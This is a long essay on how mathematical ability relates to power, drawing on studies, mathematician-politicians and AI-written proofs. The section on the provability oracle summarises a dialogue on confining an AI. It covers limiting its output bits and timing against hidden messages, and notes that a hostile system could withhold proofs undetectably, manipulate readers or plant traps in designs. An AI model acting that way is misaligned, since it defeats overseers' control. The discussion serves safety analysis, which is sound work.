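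About 22 percent of the Olympiad contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point they scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate and 2.6 percent more mathematical publications. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of ten leading departments. That ratio is imprecise because only about nine of the contestants won the medal. Still, differences in ability seem to matter for mathematical achievement even among the best teenage mathematicians in the world.

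Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule report that they also had 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations. The 34 percent figure treats a logarithmic coefficient of −0.337 as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 29 percent. On the logarithmic scale, the publication gap was as large as the gap associated with a difference of about 13 points in the contest, which is more than the standard deviation of 11.

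This is fairly good support for Chollet's 2017 view that surroundings limit what gifted people achieve. The true effect is probably larger, because the comparison includes only those who reached the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists.

Other explanations are possible. Pupils in poorer countries may train harder for the contest because it can get them into a good university, in which case equal scores would not mean equal talent. A high score might also boost a pupil's confidence or bring opportunities, regardless of ability. In an online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they can't test for this effect directly.

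The study of 2,272 medallists measured success within mathematics, so it offers little evidence about power. Its main results would not show whether a medallist had become a minister or a general. A search for the medallists' current jobs found no sign that those from poorer countries had gone into other academic subjects or prominent posts in industry instead of mathematics.

### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

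Studies of gifted children follow talented people to see whether they gain power. Swedish records let researchers start with powerful people and look up their earlier test scores, because for decades the army tested almost every man in the country at eighteen. Psychologists tested each conscript's reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. They also interviewed him and rated his emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

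*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the results for 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010 and compared men who ran companies of different sizes. It counted a company as large if it had assets of more than about $1.3 billion, and the CEO of such a company has power by almost any definition. The median CEO of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of men in cognitive ability and higher than 92 percent in the interview, and was taller than 74 percent. Fewer than one in five of these CEOs were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability. As a group, they scored slightly lower on it than doctors, lawyers and engineers.

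Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. The interview rating had a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. One centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. In Swedish business, at least, power is more closely related to intelligence than to height, contrary to Patel's guess, although he was writing about more extreme power.

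With those weights, the median head of a large company had a better combination of traits than 95 percent of men, which still left more than 60,000 men ahead of him. Among those men, lower managers outnumbered heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers turned the top job down because they didn't want it. That is reasonable, but their figures also imply that there were only about 145 heads of large companies, so nearly all able managers would have missed out even if boards had chosen purely by test score. Half of the heads had combinations below the 95th percentile, which is better evidence that other things mattered. If boards had considered only the three traits, all the heads would have come from roughly the top 0.01 percent.

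These executives' pay was more exceptional than their abilities. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9 percent of men. Heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as men outside the professions in the study, and still almost ten times as much after the researchers adjusted for all three traits.

Elected politicians in Sweden also scored higher than the people they represented, both on cognitive ability and on psychologists' ratings of their leadership potential. *Who Becomes a Politician?*, published in 2017 by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan, Olle Folke, Torsten Persson and Johanna Rickne, found this using the same military tests for local councillors and members of parliament. The difference persisted when the researchers accounted for family background, for example by comparing politicians with their own brothers.

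Comparing brothers comes closer to a causal estimate than comparing strangers, because brothers share parents and a childhood home. Adams and colleagues cite research that attributes 66 to 93 percent of the variation in the three traits to genes and surroundings that brothers share. But the abler brother may also be more ambitious or have had better teachers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate ability. Adams and colleagues likewise present their results on firms' policies as correlations.

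The Swedish studies are also limited because they leave out women and because the army tested general reasoning rather than mathematics. The scores run only from 1 to 9, and about 4 percent of men get the top score, so a future Fields medallist and a good engineering student could both get a 9.

Researchers have to study ordinary pupils to get a clearer estimate of the effects of mathematical training. In the 1980s some Danish schools let pupils combine advanced mathematics with a wider choice of other subjects, which led more pupils to take advanced mathematics. Juanna Joensen and Helena Nielsen reported in 2009 that the pupils drawn in by this change later earned substantially more, partly because they stayed in education longer. So learning more mathematics probably raises earnings, but no comparable experiment seems to have tested whether it also gives people more power.

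### Ability among the highest earners

A 2023 study by Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers suggested that family background and early good fortune, which tend to bring further advantages, matter more at the top.

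Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö replied with military test scores and earnings from Finland and Norway. In both countries, average ability kept rising with earnings, and it rose more steeply among the highest earners. The Swedish top 1 percent contained only about 590 men, which may be too few to support a general rule. Adams and colleagues found an almost straight-line relationship between traits and the logarithm of pay among Swedish chief executives, with no sign that very high intelligence was a handicap. On balance, the levelling-off seems more likely to be specific to one dataset than a general rule about power.

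American evidence suggests that mathematical skill pays best in combination with social skill. In 2017 the economist David Deming reported that the share of American workers in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction rose by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012, while the share in jobs that needed mathematics but little social skill fell by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both skills. Survey data on individual workers also showed that social skills were associated with a larger wage gain in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

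Deming explains this by the effort it takes to work with others. Two people who are good at different tasks can both gain by dividing the work, but only if they can agree who does what, explain what they need and rely on each other. Social skill makes this easier. A mathematician without it has to do more of the work himself, including tasks he does badly, so he gains less from his mathematics. This fits the Swedish finding that the interview counted for nearly twice as much as the cognitive tests.

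The trend in jobs has since reversed. Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers later found that science, engineering and computing jobs grew from 6.5 percent of American employment in 2010 to almost 10 percent in 2024. This growth weakens the claim that the market is turning away from technical people, though it doesn't refute the argument about combining skills.

### What a correlation of 0.3 would look like

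Even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest, this is not evidence that ability doesn't help people gain power, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose mathematical ability and power follow a bivariate normal distribution with an illustrative correlation of 0.3. If a person is x standard deviations above average in mathematics, his expected power is 0.3x standard deviations above average. Individuals vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. The formula is symmetrical, so it also gives expected mathematical ability from power.

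About one person in 30,000 is at least 4 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability. If the correlation between mathematical ability and power is 0.3, someone at that level has an expected power 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 12 percent. About one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average in power. Someone at that level has an expected mathematical ability 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average, or about the top 7 percent. That person would probably have been good at mathematics at school, but a large country would have millions of better mathematicians.

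Mathematical ability still helps a great deal in this example. A person at +4 in mathematics has a 3 percent chance of being more than 3 standard deviations above average in power, which is about 22 times the 0.13 percent chance for the population as a whole, but he is still very unlikely to get that far. The table shows how the results change with the correlation.

| Correlation | Expected power at +4 in mathematics | Chance that this person exceeds +3 in power | Expected mathematics at +5 in power | Chance that this person exceeds +4 in mathematics |
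|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3% | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 23% | 3.0 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 92% | 4.5 | 87% |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, about nine in ten of the people at +5 in power would fall short of +4 in mathematics. The fact that presidents are not great mathematicians therefore rules out only a very high correlation. The way to tell 0.3 from zero is to check whether powerful people are above average, and in the Swedish data they are.

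The Swedish figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between cognitive score and power. About 145 of the 1.3 million men headed large companies, or one in 9,000. If these were the most powerful men in the group, they would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in power. Their median cognitive score, higher than 83 percent of men, is about 0.95 standard deviations above average. Dividing 0.95 by 3.9 gives a correlation of about 0.24, and the same calculation for the interview rating gives 0.36. The assumption is crude, since a cabinet minister or a general may have more power than a chief executive. The correlation for mathematics alone could well be lower.

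The bell curve is also a simplification. Power is distributed far more unequally than height or test scores, so "5 standard deviations" is best read as a rank. If ability leveled off among the most powerful, as Keuschnigg and his colleagues found for earners, the calculation would overstate how able those people are.

The evidence best supports Grace's version of the sceptical argument. She expects talent to bring some advantage, but far less than in proportion to the talent, which fairly describes both SMPY's incomes and the Swedish executives. Patel's emphasis on trust and cooperation also fits the evidence from Sweden and from Deming. The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that mathematical or scientific ability has nothing to do with power. Preferences probably explain part of the gap between talent and position, but none of these studies can show how large a part.

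These correlations also can't be extended to minds far beyond the human range. Taken literally, a correlation of 0.3 means that a person would need to be 10 standard deviations above average in mathematics for their expected power to be 3 standard deviations above average, and nobody has ever been close to that. The correlation also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany mathematical talent in people, such as educated parents, long schooling and general intelligence, so it doesn't show what would happen if mathematical skill alone rose.

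All these studies also count only what gifted people gained for themselves. A cohort study like SMPY would have recorded Marian Rejewski, who first broke the German military Enigma, as a clerk at a Polish firm, and Clifford Cocks, who secretly devised an equivalent of RSA encryption years before RSA was published, as a civil servant with few publications.

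## Mathematicians who sought political office or influence

If mathematicians lack power only because they don't want it, those who did want it should have done well. LeCun's remark about Einstein relies on this, and SMPY's surveys of what gifted people want can't confirm it, because they don't show what happens to those who seek power. Some mathematicians have sought it, and a few have governed countries. Mathematics may have made them better at the job, only made them well known, or had nothing to do with their success.

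### Laplace, Carnot and Condorcet

In November 1799, days after seizing power in France, Napoleon Bonaparte made Pierre-Simon Laplace his minister of the interior. Laplace was the leading mathematical astronomer of the age and had once examined the sixteen-year-old Napoleon for the artillery. He lasted six weeks as minister, and Napoleon later complained that he looked for subtleties everywhere and brought "the spirit of the infinitely small" into administration. But few ministers could achieve much in six weeks, and Napoleon had a reason to remove Laplace whatever his abilities, since he gave the post to his brother Lucien, who had helped the coup succeed. Laplace's prestige had got him the job, and it also brought him a well-paid seat in the Senate. The restored monarchy later made him a marquis.

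Lazare Carnot held power for much longer, though he was minister of war for only six months. From August 1793 he directed the war for the Committee of Public Safety, the small group that governed France during the Terror, and from 1795 to 1797 he was one of the five Directors who ran the country after it. He helped turn a mass of conscripts into armies with food, muskets and officers. He rose to power through his technical competence, but as an engineer officer rather than a mathematician. He had written on the theory of machines before the Revolution, but most of the geometry that mathematicians remember him for appeared after 1800, when he had little power left.

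In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. Condorcet won a seat in the revolutionary parliament and in February 1793 presented a draft constitution with an elaborate voting system. He probably understood voting better than any other deputy, but he had too few allies to get the draft adopted, and the deputies set it aside for a simpler one. When he protested, they ordered his arrest, and he died in a cell in March 1794.

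### Painlevé, Borel and Bartel

Paul Painlevé, a mathematician who worked on differential equations and was twice prime minister of France, had political assets besides his mathematics. He flew as a passenger with Wilbur Wright in 1908, lectured on aeronautics, and pressed for military aircraft when few politicians knew anything about them. He had also publicly defended Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason, which gave him standing on the left. He entered parliament in 1910 and became minister of war in March 1917.

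General Robert Nivelle was then planning a great offensive. Painlevé doubted that it would work, and so did several of the other generals he consulted. Nivelle threatened to resign, the government let him go ahead, and the French army suffered more than 100,000 casualties within weeks. Painlevé then replaced him with Philippe Pétain. Painlevé had been right and had formal authority over the army, but he couldn't stop the attack without his colleagues' support. His doubts came from talking to generals, and there is little sign that mathematics contributed to them. Painlevé's first premiership, that autumn, lasted nine weeks. His second ended in November 1925, when parliament rejected his plan for the public finances.

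Émile Borel, a founder of modern probability theory, published some of the first papers on games of strategy in 1921, seven years before von Neumann's minimax theorem. He owed his ministry largely to Painlevé, who had worked with him on wartime inventions and made him minister of the navy in April 1925. Borel lost the post seven months later, when Painlevé's government fell.

Kazimierz Bartel depended even more on one man, Marshal Józef Piłsudski. Bartel taught descriptive geometry, the method of drawing solid objects on a flat surface, at the polytechnic in Lwów. After the First World War he commanded railway troops, then ran Poland's railways as minister, and he and Piłsudski became friends. When Piłsudski seized power in May 1926, he had Bartel ready to be prime minister. Bartel held the office three times, for about sixteen months in all. In September 1926 parliament voted against two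 of his ministers. Piłsudski had the president reappoint the same cabinet, and a few days later became prime minister himself and kept Bartel as his deputy.

Bartel seems to have been good at the work. He held ministers responsible for the efficiency of their departments, and as deputy he did most of the prime minister's daily business, because Piłsudski cared mainly about the army and foreign policy. His skill at organising railways had more to do with this success than his skill at geometry. He returned to his professorship in 1930, and the Germans murdered him in July 1941.

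### Nicușor Dan

Nicușor Dan, Romania's president since May 2025, won gold medals with perfect scores at the 1987 and 1988 International Mathematical Olympiads. He earned a doctorate in France, returned to Bucharest in 1998 and later founded an association that fought illegal building and won 23 court cases against local authorities. He lost the city's mayoral elections in 2012 and 2016. He also lost a vote inside the party he had founded and resigned from it in 2017. He became mayor in 2020.

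Dan wanted these offices. HotNews.ro's *Un elev care vrea să dea la Matematică* reports what he told a pupil who hoped to study mathematics. He said he ran for mayor because campaigning gave him limited power to act, and then for president because the mayor's office didn't give him enough power either. He called politics another world with different rules, and recalled that a branding firm told him before his second attempt that he had no chance. In Digi24's *Nicușor Dan spune că-și dorește, în principiu, un al doilea mandat*, he says he wants a second term in principle, but thinks 2030 is too far away to discuss.

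Dan thinks mathematics helps him in office, and in Digi24's *Cum definește Nicușor Dan fericirea* he credits it with training the brain to split a complex picture into several solvable problems. This may help him, but the medals were probably more useful to him as a candidate, since they made him known as exceptionally clever before he had held any post. Neither was enough to win him a majority by itself. He got 21 percent in the first round of the presidential election, against 41 percent for the hard-right candidate George Simion, and won the second with about 54 percent, so many of his eventual voters had first chosen somebody else. According to Teșcan (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*, a reporter asked him on 10 November 2026 whether he realised that many people had voted for him as the lesser evil.

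Dan's presidency has been difficult. In early May 2026 the Social Democrats brought down the governing coalition, and The Straits Times' *Romanian parliament confirms new prime minister after months of deadlock* describes nearly six months without a stable government, in which three of his attempts to install one failed. Prompt Media's *INSCOP Research* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,100 people that May, in which 27.6 percent were satisfied with his work and about 70 percent were dissatisfied. Almost half nevertheless thought he had tried to reduce the quarrels between the parties. Dumitrescu's *Over half of Romanians would oppose dismissing president Nicușor Dan, survey says* reports that, on a related question, 44 percent would have voted to remove him and 50.7 percent to keep him.

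Some of Dan's former supporters complain that he could have put the centre-right parties in government if he had really backed them. At the November press conference he answered that this was false because 30 percent is less than 50 percent. A journalist then asked how the Social Democrats managed to govern after winning 23 percent. Cotidianul's *Când mărimea chiar (nu) contează*, a hostile commentary, compares what Dan did before two of the votes in parliament. He ruled out early elections the day before the vote on Siegfried Mureșan, the centre-right's nominee. The day before the vote on Luca Niculescu, whose cabinet included the Social Democrats, the presidency let it be known that Dan would dissolve parliament if it rejected the cabinet. Niculescu needed 233 votes and got 280.

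The threat may have made little difference, because Niculescu already had promises of support and Mureșan, as the commentary concedes, had almost no chance. But Dan's arithmetic doesn't rebut the complaint, because whether a party with 23 or 30 percent can find a majority depends on what the other parties want and fear, which a president can influence.

### Russell, Grothendieck and Villani

Bertrand Russell helped found modern logic, was an earl, and won the Nobel prize for literature in 1950. He stood for the House of Commons in 1907, 1922 and 1923, and lost each time. These defeats are weak evidence about his abilities, since he chose seats that his side had almost no hope of winning.

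Russell tried much harder to get rid of nuclear weapons. In 1955 he drafted a manifesto that Einstein signed shortly before his death, and it led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. In 1958 he became president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in 1961, at eighty-nine, he spent a week in prison over a protest. During the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, answered Russell's telegram publicly, probably as a convenient way to sound reasonable. Pugwash may have helped bring about the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. But Britain kept its bombs, and the world's stockpile grew from under 3,000 warheads in 1955 to nearly 40,000 in 1970, the year Russell died.

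Russell's work in logic won him an audience for his political views but did little to determine what those views were. In the 1940s he wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and by the late 1950s he wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally, though his reasoning was presumably equally good both times.

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry, was at the height of his fame in 1970 when he discovered that the defence ministry funded a small part of his research institute near Paris, and he resigned. The same year he helped to found Survivre, a group that campaigned against militarism and soon also against environmental destruction, and he used invitations to lecture on mathematics to speak about both. His fame drew audiences, but most of them went on doing mathematics. The group had some influence on the early French ecology movement but broke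 up within about five years. By then France had begun one of the world's largest nuclear power programmes, which the group opposed.

Cédric Villani's career shows how quickly prestige can lose its political value. He won the Fields Medal in 2010 and entered the French parliament in 2017 as a candidate for Emmanuel Macron's new party. In 2019 he sought the party's nomination for mayor of Paris and lost. He ran anyway, the party expelled him, and he got about 8 percent of the vote. In 2022 he lost his parliamentary seat by 19 votes.

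### Kantorovich and the price of a machine

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had a mathematical solution to a problem his government faced, whereas Russell and Grothendieck had none for disarmament. In 1938 a plywood trust asked him how to divide several kinds of wood among its machines to produce as much as possible in the right proportions. He saw that many planning problems had the same form, and in 1939 he published a general method for solving them, an early version of what is now called linear programming.

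Kantorovich valued each scarce input at the extra output that the best plan could get from one more unit of it. If one more hour on a cutting machine would let a factory make two more cupboards, that hour is worth two cupboards, while another hour on a machine that already stands idle is worth nothing. A manager who knows these values can judge a new use for the machine without recalculating the whole plan, by checking whether it would produce more than its inputs are worth.

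By 1942 he had written a book applying the idea to the whole economy, but he couldn't publish it until 1959. Official doctrine derived all value from labour, but his method also gave values to machines and land. At a wartime discussion in the state planning agency, one critic reportedly objected that the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a favourite of Mussolini, had also talked about optimal solutions. A railway-carriage works in Leningrad used the method to cut steel with less waste, and is said to have got into trouble for missing its scrap quota.

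Some of the resistance was reasonable, because nobody in the 1940s could have done the calculations for a whole economy, and the figures would have come from managers who had good reason to understate what their factories could produce. But these objections don't apply to a single factory or railway, where the method could have helped immediately. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the United States Air Force, independently developed similar mathematics and a practical way of doing the calculations. His employer wanted the answers, and oil companies were soon using the method too. The difference in how quickly the two men's work spread had much more to do with their patrons than with their ability.

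After Stalin's death, Kantorovich gained supporters and eventually honours, including a Lenin Prize in 1965 and a share of the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Soviet officials adopted his methods for some tasks, but they never let his valuations guide the economy as a whole.

### What such a list can't tell us

These examples can't be used to estimate how often mathematicians succeed in politics, because Carnot and Bartel were included for having held office, and Russell and Grothendieck were already famous when they failed. Even a complete count would need a comparison with other professions, because most candidates lose whatever their profession.

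Fame also affects which successful mathematician-politicians people remember. Keith Mitchell, who has a doctorate in mathematics, was prime minister of Grenada for about twenty-two years. Faustin-Archange Touadéra, also a mathematician, has been president of the Central African Republic since 2016. Both have governed for far longer than Painlevé did, yet they rarely come up in discussions of whether mathematicians gain power.

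It isn't even clear who counts as a mathematician. Libertatea's *Dare de seamă despre un „cetățean mai presus de orice bănuială”* reports that in 18 years at Romania's main mathematical institute, Dan produced only two articles that appear in Scopus, a large research database. The piece is meant to embarrass him, and such databases cover mathematics incompletely, but he does seem to have been a much better contestant than researcher. Dan certainly counts if the word means someone with great mathematical talent, but he and Bartel hardly qualify if it means someone who proves important theorems.

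The second definition at least allows a rough calculation for Dan, because he is one of the 4,710 Olympiad contestants whom Agarwal and Gaule traced. Suppose that 500 of the roughly 2.5 billion people of the same age have led a country. A random group of 4,710 people would then have about one chance in a thousand of including such a leader, and this group includes at least one. That suggests mathematical talent doesn't keep people from high office. It can't show how much talent helps, because a group can be chosen after someone notices that it includes a president, and because the contestants also had unusually good schooling.

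These cases give LeCun's explanation mixed support. Condorcet, Russell and Villani wanted more political success than they got, so a brilliant mind and a wish for power aren't enough to secure it. Patel's account fits better, since everyone here who governed did so through a patron, a party or voters. But nearly all politicians depend on at least one of these, so it would be surprising if mathematicians were different.

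Both lists also miss mathematically gifted people who chose politics over research. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister of Singapore from 2004 to 2024, came first in mathematics at Cambridge in the 1970s, and Béla Bollobás, who taught him there, thought he could have become a world-class researcher. Lee told his tutor that a mathematician has little say in what happens in his country. His father was then prime minister, so Lee had advantages that other students didn't. But if ambitious people often reason as he did, those who stay in mathematics will be less interested in power than mathematically gifted people as a whole.

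## What a mathematics-only AI system would lack

Lee Hsien Loong could weigh mathematics against politics because he knew something about both, whereas a mathematics-only system wouldn't know that politics existed. The mathematicians who gained power or influence all relied on ordinary human abilities besides their mathematics. Rejewski knew German and guessed that operators would choose simple keys such as aaa. Thorp got two gamblers to trust him with $10,000. Blackett spent weeks persuading the Admiralty to sail larger convoys, and Simons knew whom to hire.

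Mathematicians depend on such abilities, but biographers rarely dwell on them because most people have them. Before Rejewski could begin, somebody had to decide that German radio traffic was worth reading, which no theorem about permutations implies. So even the modest success of human mathematicians probably overstates what a mathematics-only system could gain for itself.

### Abilities that go together in people

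People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If mathematical ability and skill with people are even weakly correlated, outstanding mathematicians will usually be above average with people. Even if the correlation were zero, they would typically have average social skills, which are enough to ask a favour, suspect a lie and guess what a colleague wants. A mathematics-only system would start without these abilities.

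In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems need not share the human pattern, which they call "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others.

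They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They think no single scale can rank all minds, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weight them. A person's IQ score may be evidence of wider abilities, because puzzle-solving perhaps goes with those abilities in our species, but the same score from a machine shows only that it can solve the puzzles. Likewise, a system that makes a ridiculous mistake about people may still be superb at mathematics.

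Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that abilities are closely connected in humans, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner. This is the weaker part of their case, since psychologists have found positive correlations between scores on different mental tests in almost every large sample. But their conclusion about AI doesn't depend on it. If anything, the more closely abilities are correlated in people, the more misleading human mathematicians are as a guide to a system that has only one of those abilities.

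Today's general-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, but that may well be because they learn from text about almost everything. A mathematics-only system would never see such text.

### The provability oracle

An AI system might work out that people exist even if nobody has told it about them. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how tightly people would have to restrict an AI system to make it safe. It appeared on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety.

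Alice wants a system that only answers questions. Bob objects that this is safe only if its designers can reliably give it that goal and no other. Alice imagines keeping it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, running inside three layers of simulation and knowing nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice proposes telling it nothing about people, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive, because their timing could also carry a message. When she suggests asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, Bob replies that a hostile system could use its answer to steer events towards a hostile AI.

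In Alice's final version, people choose the theorems in advance and the system tries to prove them in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs a single 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work.

Restricting an AI system to mathematics might work because the verifier leaves a hostile system little it can do. A correct verifier rejects every invalid proof, so the system can't make anyone believe a false theorem. It can withhold a proof, and the operator can't distinguish that from a failure to find one. Nobody reads the proofs, so the system can't hide messages in them either.

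But Bob now calls the system useless. Alice says it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but he thinks his own, the theory of safe AI, which he works on at MIRI, would advance by only a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking of the right theorems. So Alice lets the system suggest theorems, perhaps with the outline of an AI design. That would help Bob, but it worries him again, because the system could hide a trap in the design. Before, the system had one bit with which to influence people, and a page of text gives it thousands.

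Arbital advises anyone who proposes a restricted system to say exactly how they would use it, because the concrete plan often turns out to be either unsafe or not very useful. This is good advice, but Bob's standard of usefulness is very high, since he asks whether the system could save the world from other AI systems. Ultra would have failed that test, yet it gave Britain a large advantage over Germany.

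One comment below the dialogue compares the oracle to a very good program for satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Another points out that an operator can recover the solution itself by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, or with 0.

The same trick would work on a cipher. Suppose an operator has intercepted a message encrypted with a 128-bit key and knows enough of the original text that only one of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys fits. The operator writes 128 statements in advance, one for each position in the key. Each has the form "some key with a 1 in this position turns the known text into the intercepted message." Every true statement has a short proof, which consists of the key and a calculation showing that it works. If the system finds those proofs, the verifier's 128 answers give the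 key's 128 bits, and the operator can check the key by using it to read the rest of the message. Nobody knows whether any system could find the proofs fast enough, but restricting the verifier to one-bit answers wouldn't prevent the operator from recovering the key.

### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

The forum post *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* lists twenty ways a proof oracle could help make AI safe. The post assumes an oracle that can take a problem stated about as precisely as one in a mathematical olympiad, turn it into formal logic, prove it and write a readable summary. The oracle can also find an object with a given property.

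Some of the suggestions are already mathematics. One is to prove the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Another is to acquire six million dollars, presumably from the six unclaimed Millennium Prizes, which would turn proofs directly into money. But that is a small sum for mathematical traders. Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025 averaged more than six million dollars every two hours.

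Finding the best computer chip that a formal design language can describe would be worth far more, and engineers could state at least parts of that problem exactly. The stock market suggestion is weaker. The post proposes searching for the trading algorithm with the best returns on past data, but a program that listed the days on which each share had risen would do very well on that test and could not predict future prices.

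Much of the list depends on facts or definitions that mathematics doesn't supply. One goal is to test whether God answers prayers, which would require observations as well as a perfect model of physics. A chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest" would need exact definitions of all three words.

Commenters objected that a theorem prover normally receives a problem that somebody has already formalised, and that a system able to formalise the problems on the list would be much more than a theorem prover. The author replied that the list was meant only to refute the claim that provers would not help at all, and estimated that two or three items would be practical with the systems people are likely to build first.

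The commenters are right about most of the list. A mathematics-only system couldn't turn a worldly problem into a mathematical one, which is the first step in converting mathematical skill into power, but its operator sometimes could. Codebreaking, which the list leaves out, would be among the easiest uses to state mathematically, because cryptographers already describe their ciphers in exact formulas.

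### What the owner gains

The bombes at Bletchley Park tested rotor settings. They had no aims and never gained any power, but Britain gained a great deal from them because Bletchley had a patron that could act on the results. The inertness assumption contains two claims, that the system gains no power and that nobody gains power from it, and the first can be true while the second is false.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. It multiplies the chances of the first three steps of conversion, as if the steps were independent.

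| | States a useful problem | Solves it when rivals can't | Acts on the solution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician alone | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% |
| System alone | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Government with mathematicians | 50% | 1% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Government with the system | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |

Alone, the system does worse than any human mathematician, because it fails completely at two of the steps. A government that can manage those steps gets twenty times as much from the system as from its mathematicians. Most evidence about mathematicians' careers concerns people in the first row, so we can learn very little from it about the last row.

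AI companies may already have gained something like this advantage. In a blog post of 1 August, Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. The company spent $100,000 on computation and told Claude to look for hard findings instead of easy ones. Claude isn't a mathematics-only system, but the company chose the target and decided what to do with the answer. The announcement also seems to be an exception to Kevin Buzzard's remark that AI companies had published no mathematics about encryption.

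### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model isn't known to be limited to mathematics, but the manuscripts show what effect a large amount of purely mathematical work has once it is released. They form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results worth publishing for about one problem in eleven.

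OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two used a construction from it. Techno-Science adds that OpenAI revised fourteen of the remaining 719.

About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics papers have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the collection to prove correct or fixable. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean version, some of which may contain serious errors. The advisory group of mathematicians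 that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement matches the claim in the paper. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated twenty papers on optimisation into Lean, and experts judged 473 of 494 items faithful to the originals. The other 21, about 4 percent, differed from the papers even though Lean had accepted the code.

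Something similar happened with the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that OpenAI released in September. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

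The written proofs may often contain errors that don't invalidate their main conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking program, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, some of which may not belong to the October release. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

Human understanding is further behind. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the collection's release, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. The collection includes a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told him that this proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

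Nobody seems to have put any of the results to practical use by the end of November, perhaps because of what they prove. The Unique Games Conjecture, for example, implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than existing ones (unless P equals NP), so engineers can use a proof of it only to rule out approaches.

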